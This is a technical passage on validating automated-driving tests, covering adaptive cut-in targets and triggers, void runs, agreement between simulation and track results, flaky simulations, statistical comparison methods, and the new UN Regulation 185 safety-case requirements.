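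Bi and colleagues wanted to show that their simulation platform works, so they had no reason to discard these runs. But a tester who required only that the ego vehicle avoid a collision would have recorded a pass for a close cut-in, even though no close cut-in took place.

A run is void if the planned encounter did not occur. This is a different fault from a model leaving its validity domain. Apollo's result may accurately show what it does when a car pulls in 36 m ahead, but the testers wanted to know what it does at 7 m. The reverse happened in the earlier example with the single-track model, where the other car cut in as planned but the ego vehicle swerved too hard for the model. Testers therefore have to check both that the models stayed within their domains and that the planned encounter happened.

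### Timers, triggers and targets that adapt

In the cut-in that runs through the earlier sections, the ego vehicle drives at 120 km/h and the other car at 130 km/h. If both hold their speed, the gap reaches 20 m after 8.3 seconds, and the other car starts its lane change. Suppose instead that the ego vehicle anticipates trouble. Two seconds after the start it brakes at 1 m/s² for five seconds, and then it holds 102 km/h. While it brakes, the gap to a car that stays at 130 km/h is

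$$g(t) = -3 + 2.78\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}(t-2)^2 \quad \text{metres}.$$

Testers can control the other car in at least three ways. With fixed timing, it starts its lane change after 8.3 seconds, whatever the ego vehicle has done. With a distance trigger, it starts when the gap reaches 20 m. An adaptive target also waits for a 20 m gap, but until then it adjusts its speed to stay 10 km/h faster than the ego vehicle. The last column of the table assumes that the lane change takes three seconds and that neither car reacts further.

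| Control of the other car | Start of lane change | Gap at that moment | Ego vehicle's speed | Speed difference | Gap after lane change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned (ego vehicle holds its speed) | 8.3 s | 20 m | 120 km/h | 10 km/h | 28 m |
| Fixed timing | 8.3 s | 39 m | 102 km/h | 28 km/h | 62 m |
| Distance trigger | 5.7 s | 20 m | 107 km/h | 23 km/h | 43 m |
| Adaptive target | 8.3 s | 20 m | 102 km/h | 10 km/h | 28 m |

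Fixed timing reproduces the misfire almost exactly. The distance trigger produces the right gap, but the other car is pulling away so quickly that the ego vehicle barely needs to respond. Only the adaptive target restores both the gap and the speed difference, although both cars are now 18 km/h slower than planned. It would do slightly worse on a real track, because data about the ego vehicle's braking would reach it late. A delay of 0.2 seconds adds as much as 1 m to the gap.

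Another common trigger is the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. It doesn't work here, because the other car is faster and the gap never closes. It suits cut-ins by slower cars, such as one listed in Humanetics' *Euro NCAP AD Highway Assist Systems, Test & Assessment Protocol* (2020), an overview by a maker of track targets. The ego vehicle drives at 120 km/h and the target at 70 km/h, and the target cuts in at a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, when the gap is 20.8 m. The ego vehicle needs to brake at 4.6 m/s² to avoid a collision if it brakes at a constant rate from that moment.

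If the ego vehicle has already slowed to 100 km/h, a distance trigger set at 20.8 m means it needs to decelerate at only 1.7 m/s². A trigger set at 1.5 seconds fires later, at 12.5 m, and the required deceleration rises to 2.8 m/s². The target would have to wait until the gap was 7.5 m to make the encounter as demanding as planned. Each trigger holds one quantity constant and lets the others vary, so testers have to decide which quantity makes the encounter worth testing.

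Testers can also rehearse the scenario. Queiroz and colleagues use a simulated car that plans its cut-in during the run, but they still needed several attempts to get the manoeuvre right and find reasonable parameters. To save time, they made those attempts with a second copy of their driver model in place of the real driving system. This works as long as the stand-in drives roughly like the system it replaces. If the stand-in holds its speed, the rehearsal won't show that the real ego vehicle slows early.

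### Choreography on a test track

On a track, the other road users are robot-driven cars or soft targets that the vehicle under test can hit safely. Vaculín, Gellrich and colleagues (2020), in *Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, distinguish tests in which a traffic vehicle sets the timing from tests in which the vehicle under test sets it. In the second kind, the paths of all the targets have to change during the run. Their work was part of PEGASUS, a German research project on approving automated vehicles, which ended in 2019. They demonstrated only tests of the first kind, and even for these they concluded that their traffic car needed better controllers to stay within 10 cm of its path.

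*Realszenarien-Testen von automatisierten Fahrfunktionen* (Siegl and v. Hinüber, 2022) describes a system in which the traffic adapts automatically to the vehicle under test. Audi and the navigation company iMAR developed it from the PEGASUS results. In a test on a roundabout, a faster car pulls out to overtake at one set distance from the vehicle under test and cuts in at another. Neither manoeuvre has a fixed location, so the test works at whatever speed the vehicle under test drives at. Siegl and v. Hinüber want each traffic car to plan its own path and communicate directly with the others, because a control centre would respond too slowly at high speeds and short distances.

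A target that adapts its movement to the vehicle under test has to stop adapting at some point. *Advanced Test Tools for ADAS and ADS* (Albrecht, Barickman and Schnelle, 2021) describes a junction test by the US road-safety agency NHTSA that puts a soft target on a collision course with a car approaching from a side road. Software adjusts the target's speed to the car's until the target reaches its stop line, after which the target drives on independently of the car. If it kept adjusting, it would slow down whenever the car braked, and braking would no longer help the car avoid it.

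The release point therefore determines which part of the vehicle's behaviour affects the test result. If testers release the cut-in car when the gap reaches 20 m, any braking after that moment helps the ego vehicle, but the cut-in car cancels out the effect of any earlier braking.

Albrecht and colleagues list eight needs for tests on a closed course. These are safety for everyone involved, communication between the participants, complex choreography, a simulation to confirm beforehand that the manoeuvre is feasible, efficient testing, synchronised data, error reports, and results that are repeatable and reproducible. Some of these needs conflict. Their soft target can travel at only 80 km/h, so the cut-in at 130 km/h would need a real car, which increases the risk of damage. When the ego vehicle hits the soft target, three to five people need about 7 to 10 minutes to rebuild it.

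ISO (2026) has since standardised the messages between a control centre and the targets in ISO 22133:2026. The standard uses "test object" for everything that the control centre monitors, including the targets. A static trajectory is a path with speeds that the target receives before the test. A dynamic trajectory is unknown to both the target and the control centre at the start, and the control centre sends it piece by piece during the run. The standard also covers triggers, synchronisation points for a leader and its followers, and moving destinations that a target can pursue. It does not cover how to test a vehicle, so a run that complies with it can still be void.

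In *Scenario-based Testing on Proving Grounds*, ASAM, the standards body behind the scenario language OpenSCENARIO, describes how to turn a simulated cut-in into such messages. Each participant gets a series of phases and moves from one to the next when an event occurs, such as reaching a certain distance. The control centre compares the plan with what each target can physically do and may change the scenario to fit. Testers need a record of any such change, because the change can void a run before the ego vehicle has moved. ASAM adds that the control centre may report afterwards whether the test was performed correctly.

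Testers can also control the ego vehicle instead of the traffic. An NHTSA notice in the Federal Register (2019) lists test modes in which a vehicle without manual controls follows a pre-programmed sequence or outside commands. These modes help with existing tests of brakes and stability control, which assume a human driver. In the cut-in test, they would remove the decision being tested.

### Describing what must happen

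A control centre can report that a test was performed correctly only if someone has defined what counts as correct. Most scenario descriptions are imperative, meaning they list what each participant does, such as driving at 130 km/h and changing lanes at a gap of 20 m. A declarative description instead lists conditions that the finished course of events must meet. Neurohr and colleagues trace the declarative approach to a 2011 logic for proving that motorway traffic is safe. After several competing languages, the approach led to a standard, OpenSCENARIO DSL, in 2022.

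In Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, the example is an overtaking manoeuvre. Car 1 starts in the same lane as car 2, 10 to 20 m behind it. It must then be in a lane to the left, then 1 to 10 m ahead, and finally in the same lane again, 5 to 10 m ahead. The description contains no speeds or steering commands. Their open-source program RoadLogic turns it into a simulation in four steps:

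1. It translates the description into an automaton, a chart of stages in which a run can reach the next stage only by meeting the next condition.
2. A logic solver looks for a plan on a grid whose cells are one metre long and one lane wide. It adds one time step after another until the plan meets every condition, and rules out collisions and impossible movements.
3. RoadLogic converts the plan into waypoints for every car, and the motion planner FrenetiX drives the cars through them.
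4. A monitor compares the recorded run with the automaton. If the run does not comply, RoadLogic rejects it and makes a new plan.

Bartocci and colleagues generated ten simulations from each of seven descriptions, and all 70 matched their descriptions. Most took a few minutes to generate. However, the runs for a given description were nearly identical, because the solver tends to change only the last step of its previous plan. Randomising starting distances and other values made the runs much more varied, but some did not match the description and others timed out. Timeouts were most common in a version of the overtaking manoeuvre in which the slower car had to keep its lane.

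These success rates do not apply to a test with open behaviour. RoadLogic gives waypoints to every car, so all the cars cooperate, whereas a vehicle under test would follow its own plan. The monitor is the more useful part for such a test because it needs only the recorded run.

It is only as good as the description, though. One run on a three-lane road met every condition for overtaking, but car 1 never moved back in front of car 2. Instead, car 2 moved left behind car 1. Bartocci and colleagues ruled this out by requiring car 2 to keep its lane.

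The cut-in has the same difficulty. If the description requires only a gap of 15 to 25 m at the start of the lane change, a monitor accepts the runs with the distance trigger and the adaptive target. If it also requires a speed difference of 5 to 15 km/h, the monitor accepts only the run with the adaptive target. If it also requires the ego vehicle to be travelling at 110 to 130 km/h, the monitor rejects all three runs. This last condition restricts the vehicle under test rather than the traffic, so every run in which that vehicle slows down early is void.

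### Are adaptive targets fair?

Testers can keep either the target's motion or the encounter the same for all vehicles, but usually not both. With fixed timing, the target moves the same way in every run, but a vehicle that holds its speed meets it 20 m ahead, while one that slows early meets it 39 m ahead, so the two vehicles face different problems. An adaptive target adjusts to each vehicle to keep the encounter the same, which makes its own motion less comparable between runs. For ranking how vehicles handle close cut-ins, it is better to keep the encounter the same.

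Fixed manoeuvres also encourage manufacturers to prepare for the test. Capito, Weng and colleagues (2020), in *A Modeled Approach for Online Adversarial Test of Operational Vehicle Safety*, warn that predefined manoeuvres make it easy for an intelligent vehicle to "game the test". They propose instead a target that plans against the vehicle as it drives and, under standard assumptions, is guaranteed to catch it. But if a target can create a dangerous situation whatever the vehicle does, the vehicle is not to blame for being in it, and testers can judge only how well it escapes.

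The more serious objection is that an adaptive target may do things no real driver would. In the cut-in example, the target slows from 130 to 112 km/h only because the car it is passing has slowed down. Few drivers would do that, and an ego vehicle that predicts other cars' movements may respond to the odd behaviour rather than to the cut-in. In one test that Siegl and v. Hinüber describe, a car cuts in at roadworks while two others match the ego vehicle's speed so that it cannot escape to the left. In real traffic, the ego vehicle could often slow a little and move in behind its neighbour, but in this test the neighbour slows too, which rules out a sensible solution.

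Testers can build in some restraint. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Troublemaker*, control soft targets over a 5G network and choose their movements with a score that has three parts:

$$J = \omega_h J_h + \omega_s J_s + \omega_c J_c.$$

The first part measures danger by how close together in time the two vehicles reach the point where their paths cross. The others reward driving smoothly and obeying traffic rules, so that the target does not simply ram the vehicle. The weights $\omega$ set how much each part counts. In left turns across oncoming traffic, the system reproduced scenarios 65.2% more accurately than traditional methods and produced safety-critical encounters 3.5 times as often.

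The gain in accuracy is a good argument for adaptive control. The increase in dangerous encounters is harder to interpret, because the targets were designed to cause such encounters, and how many occur depends on the weights. The increase therefore cannot be used to estimate how often the vehicle would get into danger on a public road. The method also assumes that the vehicle under test drives smoothly and keeps a safe distance, so it may work least well on vehicles that do not.

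A reasonable compromise is to let the target adapt to the ego vehicle during the approach, have it stop adapting when the encounter begins, and limit its speed changes to those seen in recorded drivers. If the ego vehicle slows so much that the target cannot follow within those limits, the testers have learned that the ego vehicle tends to avoid the encounter.

### Pass, void run or finding?

Suppose testers run the cut-in 100 times with fixed timing. In 70 runs, the ego vehicle slows early and avoids the conflict. In the other 30, it holds its speed and the other car pulls in 20 m ahead, which leads to 3 collisions. The collision rate is 3% if early avoidance counts as a pass, but 10% if those runs are void.

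Both figures are correct, but they answer different questions:

$$\underbrace{0.03}_{\text{collision}} = \underbrace{0.30}_{\text{close cut-in occurs}} \times \underbrace{0.10}_{\text{collision in a close cut-in}}$$

Zhang and colleagues split risk in the same way, into how often a situation arises and how hard it is to handle, although their aim is to make dangerous encounters more likely. Reporting the two parts separately avoids losing information. Counting early avoidance as a pass hides how poorly the vehicle handles close cut-ins. Discarding those runs hides that it usually prevents close cut-ins, which is arguably what a good driver does, and makes a cautious vehicle look no safer than a reckless one that handles them equally well.

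Early avoidance is therefore best treated as a finding and counted separately. The 70 runs are passes if the claim is about overall safety in this situation, but they provide no evidence for a claim about close cut-ins. For that, the testers need more runs in which a close cut-in occurs, perhaps with an adaptive target. Even those runs may not give exactly 10%, because a vehicle that has already slowed down may respond differently from one that has not.

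Testers should also find out why the vehicle slowed. They can repeat the test with the other car staying in its own lane. If the ego vehicle slows just as often, it was not anticipating a cut-in. It may slow for every car that overtakes it, which would let it pass this test but would annoy the drivers behind and could cause a rear-end collision.

Settling these rules before the first run is safest, because testers who decide afterwards may be tempted to keep the convenient results. The rules also need to cover collisions in runs where the planned encounter does not take place. For example, if the ego vehicle slows early and still hits a car that pulls in 39 m ahead, it has failed an easier test than the one planned.

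## How well do simulated results agree with repeated runs and real vehicles?

Even when a simulated run keeps every model inside its validity domain and produces the planned encounter, the real vehicle may behave differently. Running the same test cases in simulation and on a track checks this directly. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports such a comparison, using a full-size automated car at the GoMentum proving ground in California.

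Their car, a Lincoln MKZ, ran version 3.5 of the Apollo driving system. The researchers scanned part of the track with lasers and cameras and built a digital copy of it for the LGSVL simulator. In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and then walks on. Three parameters vary: the delay before the pedestrian sets off (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before the hesitation (4 to 7 m) and the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 seconds). The car passes if its centre stays more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian's. Its front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre, so a distance of 2 m can mean a collision.

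Two percent of the 1,294 simulated test cases failed. The researchers ran seven of the test cases on a track: two failures (F1 and F2), three passes close to failures in the parameter space (M1 to M3), and two passes surrounded by other passes (S1 and S2). A motor pulled a dummy across the road. About eight people needed half a day to set up the track tests and another half a day for around 25 runs.

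| Test case | Minimum distance in simulation | Minimum distances on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
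| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Fremont and colleagues report that 62.5% of the test cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. The percentages are of runs (5 of 8 and 14 of 15), not test cases. Their exact 95% confidence intervals are 24% to 91% and 68% to 99.8%. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the eight runs come from only two test cases, and repeats of the same test case tend to have similar results.

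The simulation was still informative. If its results were unrelated to those on the track, at least five of the six unsafe runs would be in the group of eight only 0.9% of the time.

The 93.3% is less reassuring than it looks, because ten of those 15 runs come from the borderline cases M1 to M3 and only five from S1 and S2. None of those five failed, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%. About 1,270 of the simulated test cases passed, so if 2% of them would fail on the track, the simulation missed as many failures as it found.

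The distances are more informative than the verdicts. All five runs of M2 passed, as in the simulation, but the real car's minimum distance ranged from 3.40 to 14.38 m. The real car kept further away than the simulated one in 17 of the 23 runs, so the simulation seems pessimistic on average. But in one run of M3, the real car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, compared with 5.85 m in the simulation.

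Some of this difference arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, so it did not move exactly as planned. The researchers therefore measured the dummy's actual movement in four track runs and re-simulated each run five times with those values. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst deviation between two timed paths. A path that is 1 m off at a single point, or 1 second late throughout, scores 1. The real and simulated paths differed by 5.1 to 10.9 on average, and the five simulations of the same run differed from one another by 1.1 to 3.7.

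If the safety margin in simulation is larger than the Skorokhod distance between the simulated and real runs, the safety result also holds on the track. The largest margin among the seven test cases was 3.45 m, so deviations of 5 or more rule out this guarantee. Fremont and colleagues suggest that the deviations could come from GPS errors in the starting position, a slight uphill slope that the simulator may have modelled badly, differences between real and simulated laser scans, and the use of different computers to run Apollo.

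They also replayed the six unsafe runs to see what had gone wrong. In four, Apollo's planner switched back and forth between yielding and going first. In the fifth, Apollo predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the sixth, the only collision, it failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The collision and one of the four planning failures both happened in runs of F1. Since these two runs failed for different reasons, at least one of them probably failed for a different reason from the simulated car, even though all three were judged unsafe.

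### Comparisons since 2020

Few studies so far compare whole verdicts. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 132 compare matched simulated and real data, but most of the measurements concern images, speeds or paths. Only 50 used physical experiments with real surroundings, sensing and vehicle control as a reference.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compares four ways of running a test: entirely in software, with a real vehicle in simulated surroundings, in mixed reality, and entirely in the real world. The vehicle was a small-scale car with a camera and a laser scanner, which drove indoors among real obstacles. It ran two driving systems, one built from separate modules and one that learned the whole task. The software-only tests and those with simulated surroundings simplified important parts of the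 car's motion and sensing, while mixed reality made perception more realistic without compromising safety or control. Results from a small-scale car may not hold for a full-size vehicle on a motorway.

The 2026 racing-car study used a full-size car, but the car followed a prescribed path, so the comparison did not include any decision about which manoeuvre to make.

Accurate surroundings can make a simulation less realistic when the vehicle makes its own decisions. In *Towards Cross-Verification and Use of Simulation in the Assessment of Automated Driving*, Wagner, Groh and colleagues recorded an automated car at 100 km/h as another car cut in and braked. A satellite reference system located both cars to within about 1 cm, but the automated car's sensors placed the other car about 1.4 m too far away. A simulation built from the true positions therefore gives the driving software better information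 than it had on the road, which can change its behaviour. At a true gap of 50 m, for example, the invented planner from earlier sections would change lanes in the simulation, but on the road it would have received a gap of 51.4 m and braked. Wagner and colleagues propose using sensor models that are fitted to the particular scenario and reproduce the error.

### Why the same test case can end differently

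Before attributing a difference to the models, testers need to know how much the result varies when they repeat the simulation. It can vary because messages arrive at slightly different times. Parallel computing can also cause variation, because computers round their results, which makes the order of a calculation matter. In standard double precision, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ gives 0.6. If several processors contribute to a sum, the order can depend on which one finishes first. The error is tiny, but a closed loop feeds it back at every step, and it can grow until the vehicle chooses a different manoeuvre.

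*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* lists further causes of differences between runs for a small wheeled robot, including image processing and the varying time its neural network takes to compute. A trained network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, but if the output arrives a few milliseconds late, the robot will have moved further by then. On a real road, sensor noise means the input is never quite the same twice. A learned detector may find a pedestrian in one image and miss them in the next.

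Software engineers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail without any change to the test or the software. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) ran 128 scenarios ten times each in CARLA. Although they controlled the driving system's own randomness, 31.3% of the scenarios were still flaky. In one of them, the ego vehicle met a red car at a four-way stop. It got through safely in some runs and hit the red car in others. Sometimes the two cars blocked each other permanently, and sometimes the ego vehicle broke the deadlock by driving into the red car and a motorcyclist.

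In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran a follow-up with a newer version of CARLA and a benchmark of 220 shorter scenarios. They found that 43.6% of the scenarios were flaky. Collisions with other vehicles were among the results that varied most. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. The driving system there was a small network that used no camera images, so the choice of simulator may not fully explain the difference.

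These rates depend on the definition. In the 2025 study, a scenario was flaky if the number of violations of any rule differed between runs. A scenario in which the vehicle ran one red light in some runs and two in others counted as flaky, although the vehicle failed every time. Amini, Naseri and Nejati also found flaky tests to be common in two simulators and five test set-ups (*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2023). *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports flaky rates of only 1% to 5%.

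The researchers in that older study discarded the flaky test cases. This is reasonable when preparing data to train a classifier, but it is bad practice in safety testing, where a collision in three runs out of ten is an important finding. The alternative is to repeat runs, which takes time. The CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* took about 13 minutes each, so ten repeats of one would take more than two hours.

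### Comparing rates and distributions

If outcomes vary between runs, testers should compare how often each occurs. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) proposes models for estimating the probability of failure per scenario and gives a first example of formal reasoning about how well simulated outcomes agree with real ones.

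Suppose that near misses occur in 10% of thousands of simulated cut-ins, and that testers then make five runs on a track. The testers could decide to reject the simulation if they see at least two near misses. If the real rate is also 10%, they will wrongly reject it 8.1% of the time. If the real rate is 30%, they will reject it only 47% of the time, so a simulation that understates the rate of near misses by a factor of three would pass more often than not.

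With 20 runs, testers could reject the simulation if they saw five or more near misses. They would see that many in 4.3% of cases if the simulation were right, and in 76% of cases if the real near-miss rate were 30%.

A finding of "no significant difference" after a handful of runs is thus weak evidence of agreement. A stricter rule is to decide beforehand how far the two rates may differ, and to accept the simulation only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. For a margin of 10 percentage points around a rate of 10%, testers would need roughly 35 track runs even if the two rates were identical. At GoMentum, where a run took 10 to 15 minutes, those runs would take six to nine hours for a single test case.

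Testers get more out of each run by comparing minimum distances. Let $F(x)$ be the share of runs in which the minimum distance was at most $x$. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the simulated and the real curve:

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{sim}}(x) - F_{\text{track}}(x) \right|.$$

Comparing only averages can hide large differences between simulated and real runs. If the simulated car always stays about 5 m away, and the real one stays 1 m away in half its runs and 9 m away in the other half, the means are about the same. But the share of runs below 2 m is zero in the simulation and one half on the track, so $D$ is at least 0.5. The lower end of the distribution matters most for safety, and testers need many runs to estimate it accurately.

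### A method for a few track runs

Reisgys, in *Glaubwürdigkeit und Einsatz des szenariobasierten X-in-the-Loop-Tests für Fahrerassistenzsysteme*, a Karlsruhe dissertation examined in 2023, combines the comparison of single runs with a comparison of rates. Reisgys developed the method at Daimler Truck, with driver-assistance software for lorries. It has three steps:

1. **Prediction.** Testers simulate a test case at least 510 times, adding random errors to the models of the sensors, the vehicle and the driver. With 510 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the share of each outcome is at most 10 percentage points wide.
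2. **Plausibility check.** Every run on the proving ground needs at least one simulated counterpart with the same outcome and a similar course. Similar means that the positions of other road users relative to the lorry, the lorry's speed and its heading all stay within set limits.
3. **Validation.** A statistical test compares the shares of the outcomes in the simulation and on the proving ground.

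Reisgys made predictions for seven scenarios and took three of them through the other two steps.

| Scenario | Simulated outcomes | Real outcomes | Lowest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry at 80 km/h approaches a stationary car in the rain | 88% hit the car despite full braking | 5 of 5 hit it despite full braking | 0.44 |
| Lorry at 50 km/h approaches a crossing pedestrian | 90% avoid a collision with time to spare | 3 of 3 avoid it with time to spare | 0.66 |
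| Lorry turns right at 10 km/h beside a pedestrian | 89% brake but still collide, 9% collide without braking | 2 of 3 brake but collide, 1 of 3 collides without braking | 0.68 |

The third step uses Barnard's test. For each outcome, testers count how often it did and did not occur in the simulation and on the proving ground. They assume that both have the same true rate $\pi$, and add up the probabilities of all results at least as lopsided as the one observed. As nobody knows $\pi$, they use the value that makes this sum largest. If three simulated runs all pass and three real runs all fail, for example, only that result and its mirror image are so lopsided, and

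$$p = \max_\pi\, 2\pi^3(1-\pi)^3 = \frac{2}{64} \approx 0.03.$$

Fisher's exact test is a better-known alternative. It also assumes that the total number of passes was fixed in advance, and it gives $2/20 = 0.10$ for the same data. A chi-squared test would need more than five results of each kind, which is unrealistic because development projects seldom repeat a track test more than ten times.

Reisgys accepts the simulation if every p-value is above 0.1, and all three scenarios passed. But the test has little power with so few runs. Reisgys calculates that if half the simulated runs have a certain outcome and either none or all of the real runs do, the p-value is 0.129 with three real runs and 0.065 with four. So a simulation in which the lorry stopped for the pedestrian only half the time would also have passed after three successful stops in three real runs.

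Five runs can still reveal a large error in a simulation. Reisgys also simulated the first scenario on a dry road, where only 10 of 533 runs ended in a collision. If the testers had used that simulation for the tests in the rain, five collisions in five runs would have clearly shown that it was wrong.

The plausibility check is also lenient, since it requires only one match among more than 500 varied simulated runs. In the rain scenario, each real run matched between 35 and 331 simulated ones. In the pedestrian scenario, each matched only 15 to 20, and Reisgys suspects that the simulated paths there are systematically off. A rule that required a minimum share of matches would take such low counts into account.

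### Dividing effort between simulation and track

Track runs are expensive, so testers have to decide how many to use for checking the models. Böde, Büker and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Splitting of Test and Simulation Cases*, treat this as an optimisation problem. Virtual tests check whether the driving function meets its requirements, and physical tests check how well the models predict reality. They express both results as probabilities and use the cost of each kind of test to calculate the best mixture that guarantees a chosen probability of meeting all the requirements.

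A much simplified version shows what is at stake. For test cases chosen at random,

$$P(\text{real failure}) \le P(\text{simulated failure}) + P(\text{simulated pass, real failure}).$$

If $n_v$ simulated runs produce no failure, the first term on the right is below about $3/n_v$ at 95% confidence. If testers run $n_p$ test cases both in simulation and physically and find no false pass, the second term is below about $3/n_p$. Suppose the sum must be at most 1% and a physical test costs 100 times as much as a simulated one. The total cost is lowest when $n_v/n_p = \sqrt{100} = 10$, which means 3,300 simulated and 330 physical tests. Together, these cost as much as 36,300 simulated tests.

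However, 300 physical tests without a failure would establish the 1% directly, at a cost of 30,000. The simulation saves nothing if it supports only one claim and the testers compare only verdicts. It becomes worthwhile when one validation serves several software versions. For ten versions, physical testing would cost 300,000, while a single validation and 3,300 simulated runs per version would cost 66,000. This assumes that the simulation stays as accurate for new versions, which may drive in ways nobody has compared with reality. Testers can also manage with fewer physical runs if they compare distances and paths, because they learn more from each run.

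### What has to be reproducible

Li and colleagues insist that test results be reproducible, as in any empirical science. Testers can sometimes make a single simulated run reproducible by fixing every random seed and forcing the software modules to run in a set order. Engineers can then replay a collision as often as they like, which helps them find faults.

A perfectly repeatable simulation can be misleading as evidence of safety. If a vehicle collides in 20% of real runs, the simulation will show a collision either every time or never, so it can't give the right rate. Testers who want to estimate the rate should vary the seeds and publish them, along with the software versions and the number of runs. Another laboratory should then get a similar rate, even if individual runs differ.

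Li and colleagues also want determinacy, which means that a system that passes a test from the start of a manoeuvre would also pass from any later point in it. Even braking lacked this property in seven of the eight driving systems. Apollo needed 26 m more to stop from 27.5 m/s when it started braking at that speed than when it had started at 30 m/s and slowed to 27.5 m/s. For Autoware the difference was 22 m. A successful stop from the higher speed therefore does not show that the vehicle could start braking at the lower speed and stop in the distance that remains.

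### Manoeuvres that nobody has observed

Suppose testers run 18 test cases both in a simulation and on a track. The ego vehicle brakes every time instead of changing lanes, and the verdicts always agree. The testers can then be 95% confident that the rate of disagreement for braking is below about 15%, but they can't use these runs to set a limit for lane changes.

Braking results are still some evidence about lane changes, because the two manoeuvres share several models. If simulated and real braking agree, the modelled delay between software and brakes is less likely to be badly wrong, and so is the front radar model, which a lane change also depends on. But agreement in braking is almost no evidence about the models of the tyres' sideways grip or the rear radar. Testers can check those separately, for instance by having a human driver swerve the test vehicle on the track and comparing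 its motion with the model's. Such checks would validate the models for a lane change, but not the simulated vehicle's decision to change lanes.

A simulation that runs the same software as the vehicle may reproduce even irregular driving behaviour, provided that its inputs are accurate enough. According to Li and colleagues, some driving systems pass a test case but fail it when the whole arrangement of vehicles is rotated on the map. Testers cannot infer one result from the other, but a simulation may reproduce both. However, testers do not know how accurate the inputs must be, because an error that is harmless in one test case may change the manoeuvre in the next.

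Wagner and colleagues hold that testers can validate a simulation only locally, around a drive they can compare with reality. Testers can then vary the scenario a little and still rely on the results. How much they can vary it depends on what they change. Reisgys needed different parameters for wet and dry roads and for turning and driving straight on, and concluded that such parameters do not generally carry over to new scenarios. Changing lanes instead of braking is a change of this kind, so testers should count agreement separately for each manoeuvre and try to provoke any missing manoeuvres on the track.

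## What must a manufacturer show before an authority accepts a simulated result?

In Europe, Japan and many other places, a public body called an approval authority examines each new type of vehicle and decides whether it may go on sale. A manufacturer may trust its simulation after comparing it with track runs, but the authority has to use documents, recordings and perhaps a few tests of its own to judge whether a simulated pass counts as evidence.

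Until 2026, authorities had no worldwide rules for automated driving in general. UN Regulation No. 157 covers only lane keeping systems on motorway-type roads. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which cover systems at level 3 and above. Their drafters wanted both to have the same technical requirements, but they take effect in different ways.

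Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent those members the text in a notification dated 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gave January 2027, but UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a wait of roughly one month, which does not fit the treaty procedure.

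The global technical regulation falls under a 1998 treaty. Twelve parties, including China, the European Union and the United States, voted for it on 24 June and three abstained, according to the record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that collects UN documents on vehicle rules. The vote established the regulation but did not make it law anywhere. Each country then starts its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and notifies the forum in writing if it cannot, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency.

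### A safety case instead of a fixed test

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. One claim might be that the vehicle avoids collisions when other cars cut in on a motorway. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the new rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Auditors must examine the safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life.

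The evidence has to come from simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the main passages of Regulation No. 185 on this point, though Foretellix has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software for measuring test coverage. Assessors have to verify that the three kinds of test together cover enough to support the claims in the safety case. Manufacturers have to explain how they selected scenarios, and which metrics and targets they used to decide that the coverage was reasonable.

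This approach suits open behaviour better than a fixed test does, because nobody has to specify in advance that the ego vehicle should brake for a cut-in. A lane change can support the claim just as well. But the authority then depends on the manufacturer's evidence for whichever manoeuvre the vehicle performed, and evidence from simulated runs is only as reliable as the simulation.

### What makes a simulation credible

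The rules apply to toolchains, meaning all the models and programs that work together to produce a simulated test. Elliot London, who works for the simulation company rFpro, gives an engineer's account of the draft requirements in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*. The rules set no minimum level of detail, but a simulation's quality must be proportionate to the risk of the decision that depends on it.

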